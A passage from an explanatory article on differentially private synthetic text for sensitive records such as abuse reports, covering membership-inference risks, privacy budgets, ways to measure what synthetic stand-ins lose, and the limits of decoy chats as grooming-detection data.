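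The most exposed canaries had a typical opening and an unlikely ending. The model often writes the opening by itself, and may then continue with the ending it has memorised. Among reviews, these canaries reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for wholly typical ones and 0.67 for those without a typical opening. This small advantage disappeared at the 1% threshold. Still, many accounts of abuse probably follow this pattern. For example, hundreds of reports could open with "My ex keeps turning up", but only one of them goes on to describe a tracker under a half-owned Fiat.

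Because few real records appear 12 times in a corpus, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested real records that appeared only once, concentrating on atypical ones. The records came from hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack reached an AUC of 0.64 on the discharge summaries and about 0.8 on the other three collections, where it caught 34% to 61% of members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members. These collections had only about 4,000 to 5,000 records each, which may be why a single record was so detectable.

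### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy sets has an exact form. Let *M* be the whole process that turns a corpus into synthetic text, and let *D* and *D*′ be two corpora that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The process is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

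*S* could be, for example, the set of all synthetic corpora that mention a green Fiat. With ε = 1, adding Dana's report can make such an output at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

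The limit applies even to an attacker who knows every other record in the corpus, so it also applies to Curtis, who has private knowledge of the sister and the petrol stop. None of the edits in the previous section could offer this protection. Curtis could still read an invented story that happens to resemble Dana's and decide that it is hers.

The formula also limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the calculated limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly by Google researchers, describes an ε of up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable, and notes that most work on synthetic data uses values in the second range. But it calls the formal protection at ε = 10 "almost vacuous" and recommends testing the output with attacks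 before release.

Such tests suggest that the protection is better in practice than the formula guarantees. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned with values of ε from 0.5 to 4, the AUC for atypical records fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. Even these figures may overstate the leakage, because each is the best of 32 ways of scoring the records, chosen with hindsight from 100 trials, and the best of 32 would probably exceed 0.5 if nothing leaked.

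Differential privacy removed less of the leakage from atypical records than from randomly chosen ones, and a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the leakage that remained. Sun and colleagues could not predict which records these would be from their length or rarity, and the records differed between generation methods. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by removing the riskiest records beforehand.

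Anyone can copy the synthetic corpus, label it or train on it without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the private records. Using those records again adds to the privacy loss, so two releases with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 2. If a helpline published a new corpus with ε = 1 every month to keep up with new tactics, the combined ε could reach 12 in a year for a client whose reports went into all of them.

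### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends on what the developer treats as one record. Suppose each record has ε = 1, and Dana sends the helpline 20 messages in four conversations. If each message is a record, removing one leaves 19 others that may mention the tracker, and the limit for everything she wrote is ε = 20, a much weaker guarantee. If each conversation is a record, the limit is ε = 4. It is ε = 1 only if all her messages together count as one record.

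*How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends protecting whole users wherever possible. The simplest way is to keep only one conversation per user, but this discards much of what frequent users wrote. Keeping several requires either more noise or a method that limits each user's total influence. Most papers on private text don't define a record, which suggests that their methods protect single documents. If so, their values of ε aren't comparable with those of a system that protects users.

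Even protection for whole users has gaps. If Dana has two accounts, her effective ε doubles. If her sister also writes in about the tracker, its existence appears in two people's records and gets weaker protection than something only Dana mentioned. One remedy for group chats and email threads is to count each conversation as belonging to everyone in it and cap the number of conversations per person. The guide also recommends removing names and numbers before training, preferably by replacing them with surrogates, as a backup in case many people share a secret or the software has mistakes.

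### Three places to add the noise

Every private method adds random noise at the point where information leaves the private records. The three main methods do this while training a model, while choosing each word, or while selecting finished texts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* compares what they require and produce:

| | Private fine-tuning | Combined predictions | Noisy votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records needed | Tens of thousands | About 1,000 for every 25 synthetic records of 200 tokens, at ε = 10 | Can work with fewer than 1,000 |
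| Access to a public model | Its weights | Its next-word probabilities | Its written output |
| Synthetic records produced | Any number | Few, and short | Usually no more than the private records |
| Quality at ε below 1 | Poor | Poor | The best of the three |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

**Private fine-tuning.** In ordinary training, software draws a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of adjustments to the model's weights that would make that record more likely. The private version, DP-SGD, first shrinks any gradient larger than a fixed size *C* to *C*, which limits how much each record can contribute. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and adjusts the weights. After many rounds, the developer gives the model a prompt such as "a report of stalking" and collects what it writes.

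This treatment preserves common patterns much better than rare ones. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 reports, of which 300 mention unwanted calls and one mentions a jointly owned car. If the 300 gradients all point the same way, together they can move the model by up to 300*C*, while the gradient from the car report can move it by at most *C*. Noise of about *C* in each direction barely affects what the model learns about the calls but can cancel out what it learns about the car.

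With enough records and computing power, fine-tuning usually produces the best text, even when the private records differ greatly from what the public model has seen, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. To save time, training software often packs several short records into one sequence, which can change what the privacy guarantee protects. The privacy calculation also usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random, but most software shuffles the records and goes through them in order. The true ε can then be up to four times the stated value.

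**Combined predictions.** This method leaves the public model unchanged. The developer puts different private records into each of many prompts that ask for a similar text, and the model predicts the next word for each prompt. Software combines the predictions, limiting each prompt's influence, and chooses one word partly at random. It adds that word to every prompt and repeats the process.

Each word uses up some of the privacy budget, so long texts use a lot of it. Some versions use less by checking whether the public model would have predicted the same word without seeing any private records. If so, they use that word and draw on the budget only for words where the private records make a difference. Combining predictions also favours whatever the prompts agree on. If one prompt in 40 contains a tracker and the others contain phone calls, the next word after "he kept" will probably be "calling".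 In tests, the resulting texts represented the original collection poorly, although grouping similar records before combining predictions helps.

The best-known method that uses noisy votes is private evolution. A public model first writes a pool of candidates from a general description, without seeing any private records. Software converts the candidates and the private records into embeddings, and each private record counts as one vote for the candidate closest to it. The software adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. The public model then writes variations on these, and the software repeats the vote. After several rounds, the surviving candidates become the synthetic corpus.

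The model that writes the candidates never receives private text, and the method works with any model that a developer can pay to use. But the private records can only vote for text that the model is able and willing to write. If it has never seen a form of abuse described, or refuses to describe it, the records will have no suitable candidate to vote for. Rare cases also get few votes, and noise that hardly changes a total of 200 votes can easily wipe out a total of two. Someone also has to write the opening prompts without reading the private records, which is difficult when nobody outside the helpline knows what the reports look like.

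### The cost for rare cases

The definition of differential privacy itself shows how much a rare case can lose. Suppose *k* records in the corpus describe a particular tactic, and let *p* be the probability that a generated record would describe it if none of those *k* records were there. Under pure differential privacy, putting one of them back multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. Putting back the next does the same, so after all *k*

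probability that a generated record describes the tactic ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *p*

If ε = 1, three records contain the tactic, and *p* is one in a million, the factor is e³, or about 20, so the tactic can appear in at most about 20 of every million generated records. In a corpus of 10,000 reports, its real rate is 300 in a million, at least 15 times as high. A synthetic corpus of the same size would contain at most 0.2 cases on average, so it would usually contain none.

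With ε = 8, the factor for three records is e²⁴, or about 26 billion. Multiplying this by one in a million gives about 26,000, far above the maximum probability of 1, so the formula no longer sets any limit. Even a single record could raise the tactic's rate to about 3,000 in a million, 30 times its real rate in the corpus.

The limit allows the synthetic corpus to match the real rate only if e^(*k*ε) · *p* is at least *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Solving for ε gives

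ε ≥ ln(*k* / (*n* · *p*)) / *k*

In the corpus of 10,000 reports, a tactic found in one record needs an ε of at least 4.6. The minimum falls to 1.9 for a tactic found in three records and to 0.7 for one found in ten. Even when ε meets the minimum, the tactic may not appear, because the noise and the shrinking of gradients can still remove it.

A δ above zero loosens the limit considerably for cases this rare. For 10,000 records, a typical δ is about 40 in a million. Over the same three steps at ε = 1, it adds δ · (1 + e + e²) to the limit, or about 440 in a million, which is more than the tactic's real rate. Most fine-tuned generators use a δ of this kind, so the guarantee would allow rare cases to appear in their output. When those cases disappear, the cause is how the method treats small signals.

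All of this applies only to what the generator learns from the private records. A public model may already have learned the tactic from its training data. News stories and advice columns often discuss hidden GPS trackers, for instance, so *p* may be fairly high and the limit may not matter. The limit matters most for tactics that victims have reported privately and nobody has yet described in public. A safety team most needs to learn about these tactics, but protecting the first three people to report one also requires hiding most of what is new in their reports. The guarantee doesn't cover the public model's training data either. If Dana once posted her story on a forum and the model learned it there, the noise doesn't protect her.

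Tables of personal data show a similar loss for smaller groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared synthetic with real US census survey data for white and Black men and women. With one widely used method at ε = 1, the error was about 14 for white people and 29 for Black people. The gap was just as large without any privacy limit, so noise was not the main cause. Modelling each group separately narrowed the gap at high values of ε but not at ε = 1, where the smaller groups had too little data to overcome the noise.

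Protecting unusual people more strongly tends to make synthetic data less accurate about them. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reduces the influence of unusual records so that the people they describe face about the same risk as everyone else, but warns that the output may then describe minorities less accurately. Zhao and colleagues point out that making the data more realistic can expose the same people more, and that average scores for privacy and quality hide both problems.

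### Google's on-device safety classifier

Google used private fine-tuning for a safety classifier in 2024. It was preparing a language model to run on phones and wanted a second model to check each response for inappropriate content. The examples of unsafe content for training the classifier came from internal data and were highly sensitive, so Google generated a private synthetic version and trained the classifier on that (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024, *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*). Its engineers could then filter, extend and mix the examples more freely than they could have with the originals.

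Google did not publish the classifier's accuracy or the value of ε. The case therefore shows that a large company found the method usable, but not how much unsafe content the classifier missed. The published tests used film reviews, business reviews and news articles. Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each collection, generated a synthetic version, trained classifiers on that version and tested them on real records.

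The best results came from adjusting only about 20 million parameters with a technique called LoRA. Adjusting all of them was worse because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, and adjusting only 41,000 gave the model too little capacity to learn. In many of the tests, classifiers trained on the synthetic records beat classifiers trained with DP-SGD directly on the real ones. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that the generator's earlier training on public data helped. That advantage is probably greater for film reviews, which are plentiful online, than for private reports of abuse. The comparison also doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by not training on the real records without DP-SGD.

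### Improvements since 2024

Recent work has reduced some of these losses and made private generation possible with less compute. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a method by Tan and colleagues (2025) that sorts the private records by topic, makes a noisy count of each topic, and fine-tunes a small model to write about a given topic. The method then prompts the model for each topic in proportion to its noisy count. With 140 million parameters, the model matched or slightly beat a privately fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion, especially at strict values of ε. For abuse data, this gives a developer some control over the mix of cases, but the count for a topic with only two or three records will still be unreliable.

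The other two methods have also improved. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod and colleagues, 2025) starts from the public model's prediction for each word and limits how far the private records can shift it. This reduces the privacy loss and requires far fewer prompts. Hou and colleagues (2025) use the votes in private evolution to train the model that writes the candidates. When two texts from the same prompt receive different numbers of votes, the model learns to write more like the one with more votes. Training lets the model go beyond what it could write at the start, but the developer needs access to its weights.

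Some newer methods add all the noise in one step. EPSVec, one of the generators that Sun and colleagues tested, measures how private records differ from text generated by a public model, adds noise to that measurement once, and uses it to steer the model. The developer can then generate as many records as needed without further privacy loss. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of word by word. Noisy embeddings of the private corpus guide each pass. On two datasets, this method's text was closer to the real records and more useful than text from DP-SGD or private evolution, and the method ran much faster than private evolution.

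Most private generators have produced texts of at most a few hundred tokens, and their output tends to be shorter than the real records. That may be long enough for a single message to a helpline, but a generator that writes one short exchange at a time may leave out the repetition that marks coercive control.

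## How to measure what a stand-in loses

A generator can drop a tactic that only three people reported, or shorten every conversation to a few lines, and still produce text that reads well. Developers can check for such losses in several ways, but each method misses some of them.

### Similar words and topics

The simplest measures compare the real records and the stand-ins directly. Software counts how often each word occurs in each collection and calculates how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. To compare meaning, it converts every text into an embedding and compares the two sets of points. The Fréchet distance, a common score of this kind, compares only the centre and spread of each set.

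These scores detect the wrong vocabulary or the wrong mix of topics, but a single number can't show whether the stand-ins are unrealistic or just incomplete. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, therefore split the distance in two. Let *N* be the average distance from a stand-in to the nearest real topic. Let *W* be the average distance the stand-ins would have to move, by the shortest routes, to reproduce the real mix of topics. Let *κ* be the average distance between two real records chosen at random. Then

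fidelity = e^(−*N*/*κ*)

diversity = e^(−(*W* − *N*)/*κ*)

The best possible value for both scores is 1. "Fidelity" here means only that each stand-in resembles something real, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this field.

Suppose half of the real stalking reports are about phone calls and half are about trackers, and the two kinds are one unit apart. A generator that produces only flawless phone-call reports has *N* = 0, so its fidelity is a perfect 1. But half of its reports would have to move one unit to match the real mix, so *W* = 0.5. Since *κ* is also 0.5, diversity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Wang and colleagues generated several sets of maths problems with similar fidelity but different diversity, and the models they fine-tuned on the more diverse sets solved more of the test problems.

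Synthetic psychiatric records show the same kind of gap. In *MoodAngels* (2025), they scored 0.72 for reproducing the typical patterns of real records but only 0.44 for covering their full variety.

Even a diversity score can stay high when rare cases are missing, because it weights each kind of case by how common it is. Suppose real reports fall into 20 kinds, all equally far apart, and the rarest makes up 1% of them. A generator that leaves out this kind and reproduces the other 19 perfectly still scores 0.99 for diversity. Finding the gap requires labeling the records by kind and counting each kind separately.

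### Telling real from synthetic

Another test is to train a classifier to tell stand-ins from real records. If the classifier is right only about half the time, it has found no usable difference between them.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier recognised the imitations with at least 85% accuracy under the usual prompts, and with 70% to 80% accuracy after the researchers optimised the output. Toxicity was among the strongest clues for nearly every model on all three platforms, which suggests that synthetic abuse data may also differ from real abuse.

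The test shows that two collections differ, but not whether the difference matters. On X, the number of emojis helped identify the imitations, but a classifier for threats may not need realistic emojis. Making imitations harder to detect doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. When Pagan and colleagues picked the least detectable of 20 candidate replies, the chosen replies were further in meaning from what the user had written.

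A missing rare category hardly affects this test. If stand-ins are perfect except that they lack a kind of case that makes up 1% of real records, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time.

Human judges are worse at spotting machine-written text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell which texts a model had written. The readers in Wen and Li's study did no better with interviews. Text that fools readers can still differ measurably from real text. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 reconstructed the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations. A judge model rated how much each message read like a user's, on a scale from 1 to 5. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94,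 with the largest gap in the pacing of information.

People also read one text at a time, so they can judge whether each text is plausible but not whether the dataset's proportions are right. A counsellor could approve 1,000 generated reports without noticing that none of them mentions children. Specialists can still notice that a police procedure is wrong or that no client would phrase a fear that way. In the news study, people who reported relevant expertise judged more accurately, and accuracy fell after about 30 texts, so short sessions with experts are probably the best use of human judges.

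### Training on stand-ins, testing on real records

For training data, the most direct measure is to train one classifier on the stand-ins and another on the real records, then score both on the same unseen real records. The gap between their scores is the loss for that task. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2025) compared several ways of rewriting personal text and found that the loss can be very different from one task to another.

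A framework published in *Computational Linguistics* first scores the rewritten text on meaning, style and divergence. It measures meaning by how closely the embeddings of the text's words match those of the original, and style by how similar the two are in grammar and in personal habits such as punctuation and contractions. Divergence is how little exact wording they share, which is a rough indicator of privacy. The framework then tests the rewritten text by training classifiers on it and by trying to identify who wrote the original.

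One task was to tell positive tweets from negative ones. In a much harder task, the classifier had to find where a person's mood changed in each of 500 series of posts from TalkLife, a peer-support site for mental health. Sudden switches made up only 5% of the labels. To test privacy, Chim and colleagues tried to match each rewritten series to its author among 37,900 users, using everyone's full posting history. This is a worst case because few real attackers would have all those posts.

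| Training text | Meaning | Style | Divergence | Tweet sentiment (F1) | Sudden mood switches found | Authors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | – | – | – | 0.77 | 19% | 100% |
| Small edits by fixed rules | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 16% | 99% |
| Translation to German and back | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 15% | 97% |
| Translation to Chinese and back | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 18% | 73% |
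| Paraphrase by Llama 2 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 9% | 5% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1% | 0% |

(F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score. Meaning, style and divergence are for the TalkLife posts.)

The easy task hid most of the damage. Rewriting with differential privacy turned one tweet, "cuz I see y'all drawn", into text that began "This article is over 2 years old", yet the classifier trained on such output lost only 0.05 on tweet sentiment. On TalkLife, the classifier trained on text from the same method found almost no sudden switches. A developer who validated a generator on film reviews or tweets could easily miss a similar failure in crisis messages.

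The scores for meaning and style did not reveal this loss either. The Llama paraphrases and the differentially private text scored nearly the same, but classifiers trained on the paraphrases found 30% of gradual mood changes, compared with 4% for those trained on the private text. By Fréchet distance, the private text even appeared closer in meaning to the original posts than the paraphrases did (0.34 against 0.82, where lower is closer). Scores that compare texts pair by pair and scores that compare whole collections often ranked the methods differently, with rank correlations from 0.02 to 0.94.

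Text that kept more of the original style usually trained better classifiers, but there were exceptions. A classifier trained on rewrites that changed the grammar consistently across a person's posts found 18% of sudden switches, compared with 12% for rewrites meant to keep the original grammar. Still, more useful text generally protected privacy less. The paraphrases protected nearly everyone, but a classifier trained on them missed about half of the sudden switches that one trained on real posts would have found.

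Some developers run the test in reverse, training a classifier on real records and scoring it on synthetic ones. A very good score can then be a warning sign. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) points out that a classifier may do better on synthetic records than on real ones only because the generator removed the outliers.

### Whether systems keep the same ranking

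Developers often use a test set to choose between systems. A synthetic test set can serve that purpose even if its scores are all too high, as long as the better system still scores higher. Kendall's τ is the usual measure of how well the rankings from the original and synthetic sets agree. It is the share of system pairs ranked in the same order on both sets minus the share ranked in opposite orders, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

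*HateBench* (2025) reports how well eight hate-speech detectors did on text from six language models and on human-written posts. Every detector did worse on the human posts, by 0.12 to 0.24 in F1. TweetHate, an open detector, came first on both, but OpenAI's moderation tool fell from second place to fourth and Google's Perspective rose from fourth to second. Of the 28 pairs of detectors, 23 kept their order, which gives a τ of 0.64. Testing only on the generated text would therefore have identified the best detector but overstated how well all eight did on real posts. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two collections covered, since nobody matched them case by case.

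The overall ranking also hid reversals between groups. Perspective did better with text about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than with text about straight people when the text came from human posts, but worse when it was generated.

Synthetic data seems to preserve rankings better for some design choices than for others. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that look up documents to answer questions. Generated questions ranked different search settings in much the same order as human questions did. When the systems used different language models, the two rankings often disagreed, and for some measures they were partly reversed. This may be because a generated test favours models that write like its generator. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that queries written by GPT-4 favoured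 search systems built on GPT-4, although the overall rankings still agreed fairly well with those from human queries.

A test that is too easy can't show which system is better. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports a small comparison in which two safety classifiers scored close to a perfect 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations that the researchers describe as human-written, one scored 0.997 and the other 0.695.

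A generated test also changes when its generator changes. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the original HateBench procedure and broadly confirmed its findings. GPT-4 had written 312 hateful texts for the first version, but this time it and two newer OpenAI models wrote none, while a small Mistral model wrote 1,253. The new test therefore contains the kinds of hate speech that the more permissive models will write.

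### What 184 pairs can show

Researchers who compare real records with stand-ins often report "no significant difference". In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when asked to translate or summarise harmful text. They generated the harmful text with an uncensored model. To check that this was acceptable, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts and kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged.

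Chu and colleagues then counted how many of nine tasks led to a harmful response, for the real posts and for the rewrites. The averages were very close for all nine models. For Gemini 3 Pro, they were 3.18 with the real posts and 3.10 with the rewrites. The researchers reported no significant differences and concluded that synthetic data were suitable, but gave no intervals.

A simplified case shows why the interval matters. Take one model and one task, so that each post either draws a harmful response or doesn't. Suppose the real post and its rewrite give different results in 10% of the pairs, or about 18, split evenly. The measured difference is then zero, and its standard error is

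√(0.10 / 184) = 0.023

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±4.6 percentage points. The data would be compatible with real posts drawing harmful responses 4.6 points more often than the rewrites. If the measured rate is 10%, the true rate for real posts could be as high as 14.6%. Averaging over nine tasks probably narrows the interval, by an amount that depends on how often the pairs disagreed.

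An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first declares a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. In the simplified case, that interval is ±3.8 points, so the rewrites would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2.

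Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed. If *d* is the share of pairs that disagree, *m* is the margin and there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² · *d* / *m*²

With *d* = 0.10, a margin of 5 points requires about 250 pairs, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,550. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs. If the true difference is small but nonzero, the test requires even more.

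Singh also recommends reporting the disagreements, because equal averages can hide them. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Similarly, stand-ins could match the average failure rate of real records while causing failures on different cases.

A larger sample would not fix the way the moderation tool selected the posts. The tool had flagged all 200 originals, so the comparison left out any harmful post that it cannot recognise, such as a threat in coded language. It then removed 16 rewrites, some of which may have become harmless and others too subtle for it to detect. If all 16 originals had drawn harmful responses and none of their rewrites had, including these pairs would have added 8 points to the difference. The same tool also judged the models' responses, and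 it agreed with human annotators only 81% of the time.

The check also covered a different kind of stand-in, rewrites of real posts. The main experiments used text that a model had written from scratch, in answer to questions it had made up. The rewrites are likely to be closer to real posts.

### When a measurement responds to style

A stand-in can also distort the measurement itself. To test a membership inference attack, researchers need some records that the model was not trained on. Suitable records are hard to find, so some researchers generate them. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) tested this approach on GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data are known.

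The simplest attack relies on a model giving higher probability to text from its training data. When tested on GPT-Neo with human-written Wikipedia text, both from the training data and from outside it, the attack had an AUC of 0.66, somewhat better than guessing. Naseh and Mireshghallah then kept the first 30 tokens of each text from outside the training data and had Llama 3.1 write the rest. The AUC fell to 0.20, which means the attack ranked the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the actual training text in four out of five comparisons.

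Language models tend to assign high probability to each other's text as well as their own, so the attack was detecting machine-written text. Text from GPT-3.5 also pushed the AUC below 0.5, to 0.39. The effect was less consistent on scientific papers, where the AUC stayed above 0.5 for two of the five generators.

One attack, which adjusts for how well a text compresses, never scored below 0.5, and the researchers consider it more robust. But it was probably also responding to machine style, which inflated its scores. With text from Llama 2 it scored 0.996 on scientific papers, while no attack scored above 0.79 when all the text was human.

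Safety classifiers can go wrong in a similar way. *HateBench* found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. The classifier Perspective correctly passed 82% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. A developer who tested Perspective only on GPT-4's text would largely have measured the amount of profanity in that text. One safeguard is to have the same model write both sides of a comparison, so that the model's style can't distinguish them.

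### A short protocol

1. **State the use.** "Train a classifier that sends stalking reports to a counsellor" is specific enough to test. "Realistic reports" is not.

2. **Hold out real records before making any stand-ins.** A real holdout is a small set of real records, kept under guard and used only for checking. It should include cases that people found and automatic tools missed, and people should label it. When Becker and colleagues had a model label hate speech, its F1 ranged from 0.75 for text about Asian people to 0.96 for text about Christians.

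3. **Report results by category, with counts and intervals.** If the holdout has 20 reports about trackers and two classifiers disagree on 10% of them, the 95% interval is roughly ±14 points. That is too wide to show that the stand-ins are good enough for such cases, however good the overall average is.

4. **Set the acceptable loss in advance.** For instance, a helpline might accept a drop of 2 points in the share of all reports caught, and 5 points in any category where a miss could cost a life. If the interval extends beyond the limit, the helpline has not shown that the stand-ins are adequate, and it needs more real records or has to train on real ones.

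## Adults posing as children: decoy chats in grooming detection

Developers can check stand-ins against real records only if someone can share those records. Police forces hold most records of online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Researchers who build grooming detectors have therefore relied on decoy chats, where the "child" is an adult trying to catch offenders. The offender is real and usually believes the child is too, so the offender's messages may be close to those a real child would receive. The decoy, however, is acting, and the decoy's aim of getting a conviction changes the conversation.

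### How decoy chats became the standard data

Most of the decoys in these datasets worked for Perverted Justice, a US non-profit organisation. Its volunteers pretended to be children in chat rooms from 2004 to 2019 and helped the police convict the adults who approached them (Kinzel, 2021, *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers*). The organisation published the transcripts after the convictions, and its archive contains 622 chats. No child appears in them, so there was no victim's identity to protect. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) describes the archive as the only public source of grooming chats and attributes the lack of chats with real children to privacy.

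The archive became a benchmark in 2012 through PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions in which research teams work on the same task. In *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, teams had to find the offenders in a large set of chats, then the lines that identified them as offenders. The training set had 66,914 conversations between 97,671 users, of whom only 142 were offenders, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, which describes the University of Antwerp's entry. The offenders' chats came from Perverted Justice, so the "minors" in them were adults, although the organisers told teams that the data included both minors and adults pretending to be minors.

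The best team at identifying offenders scored 0.93 out of 1, on a measure that favours precision over recall. The same team scored 0.0002 for finding the incriminating lines, on a measure that favours recall, and the highest score on that task was 0.48. These low scores are partly due to the organisers giving no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming. Still, a system can evidently recognise the offenders in these chats without locating the behaviour that makes them dangerous, and it may be relying on features that only decoy chats have. Anyone can download the data, as *PAN12 Deception Detection* (2012), and researchers were still testing detectors on Perverted Justice chats in 2026.

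### Sixty chats compared

Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021) compared decoys with real victims in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*. They first reviewed 32 studies of online grooming, of which sixteen used real victims' cases, ten used volunteers' chats, one used police chats, and five used a mixture. Researchers can therefore obtain real cases, but those who train classifiers have relied on stings.

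Ringenberg and colleagues then assembled 60 chats with convicted offenders. Twenty of the offenders had talked to Perverted Justice volunteers, 20 to police officers posing as children, and 20 to real victims. US police agencies supplied the officers' and victims' chats, and the researchers worked with versions that contained no images or identifying details.

Two annotators labelled lines in the chats with six stages of grooming, such as forming a friendship and assessing the risk of getting caught, and 14 tactics, such as compliments and coercion. One was an expert on child exploitation and the other was an undergraduate with little experience of the subject. After practising on three chats, they both coded the same six chats and agreed on more than 80% of the labels. The expert coded the remaining 51 alone.

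The results for length and for the six tactics that differed significantly were:

| | Volunteers | Police | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in lines | 1,425 | 257 | 523 |
| Age difference mentioned | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Sexual history discussed | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Personal compliments | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Questions about what the other person would agree to | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Phone calls discussed | 75% | 25% | 55% |
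| Control handed to the other person | 100% | 70% | 75% |

Chats with volunteer decoys were nearly three times as long as chats with victims, although psychologists had predicted that stings would be shorter than real grooming because a decoy wants a quick arrest. The police chats were short partly because the transcripts were incomplete. Some began midway through a conversation, and others stopped when the officer had enough evidence or moved to another app. Lengths also varied widely within each group. Among victims, the standard deviation was 743 lines, more than the mean.

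Length alone could produce some of the other differences, because the percentages measure only whether a tactic appeared anywhere in a chat. If each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a phone call, 76% of chats with 1,425 lines would mention one, compared with 41% of chats with 523 lines and 23% of chats with 257. The observed figures were 75%, 55% and 25%, so volunteers may not have talked about phone calls more often per line than victims did. Length can't explain the result for age, because the police chats were the shortest and 90% of them mentioned the age difference, compared with 35% of the victims' chats. Sexual history and compliments were also more common in the police chats than in the victims' chats.

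Eight tactics showed no significant difference: coercion, sexual violence, bragging, roleplay, discussion of images, video chat, sad life stories and negative remarks about one's own looks. But with 20 chats in each group, the study could have missed large differences. If coercion had appeared in ten of the victims' chats and five of the volunteers', the difference would not have been significant in a standard test. The sample is also too small to give much confidence in the weaker positive results. Ringenberg and colleagues tested 14 tactics, and after a strict correction for that number, only the age difference and the questions about what the other person would agree to would remain significant.

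The expert could probably tell which kind of chat each one was, so expectations may have influenced the labels. The annotators initially had a separate category for sexual talk that the child resisted, but dropped it because they often disagreed about what counted as an implied refusal. The percentages therefore can't show whether decoys refuse the way children do. In their informal notes, the researchers observed that real victims ended uncomfortable conversations sooner and more firmly than decoys did.

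### Why decoys and children talk differently

A decoy has to collect evidence, including proof that the offender knew the child was under 18, so decoys tend to state their age early and get the offender to acknowledge it. In the real victims' chats, both people often seemed aware of the age gap but did not discuss it. When victims did bring it up, they sometimes presented it as a fault of their own. If a classifier were trained on decoy chats, most of its examples of talk about age would be formal exchanges near the start of a chat.

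*The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg's doctoral dissertation, explains that decoys, whether volunteers or officers, also work under restrictions. They may not make the first contact, suggest a meeting or begin a sexual conversation, and can only encourage the offender to do so. Ringenberg and colleagues found that when offenders were vague, decoys kept asking them to explain what they meant, which real victims did not do. Decoy chats therefore probably contain more explicit statements of intent than real grooming does, and a classifier can easily detect such statements.

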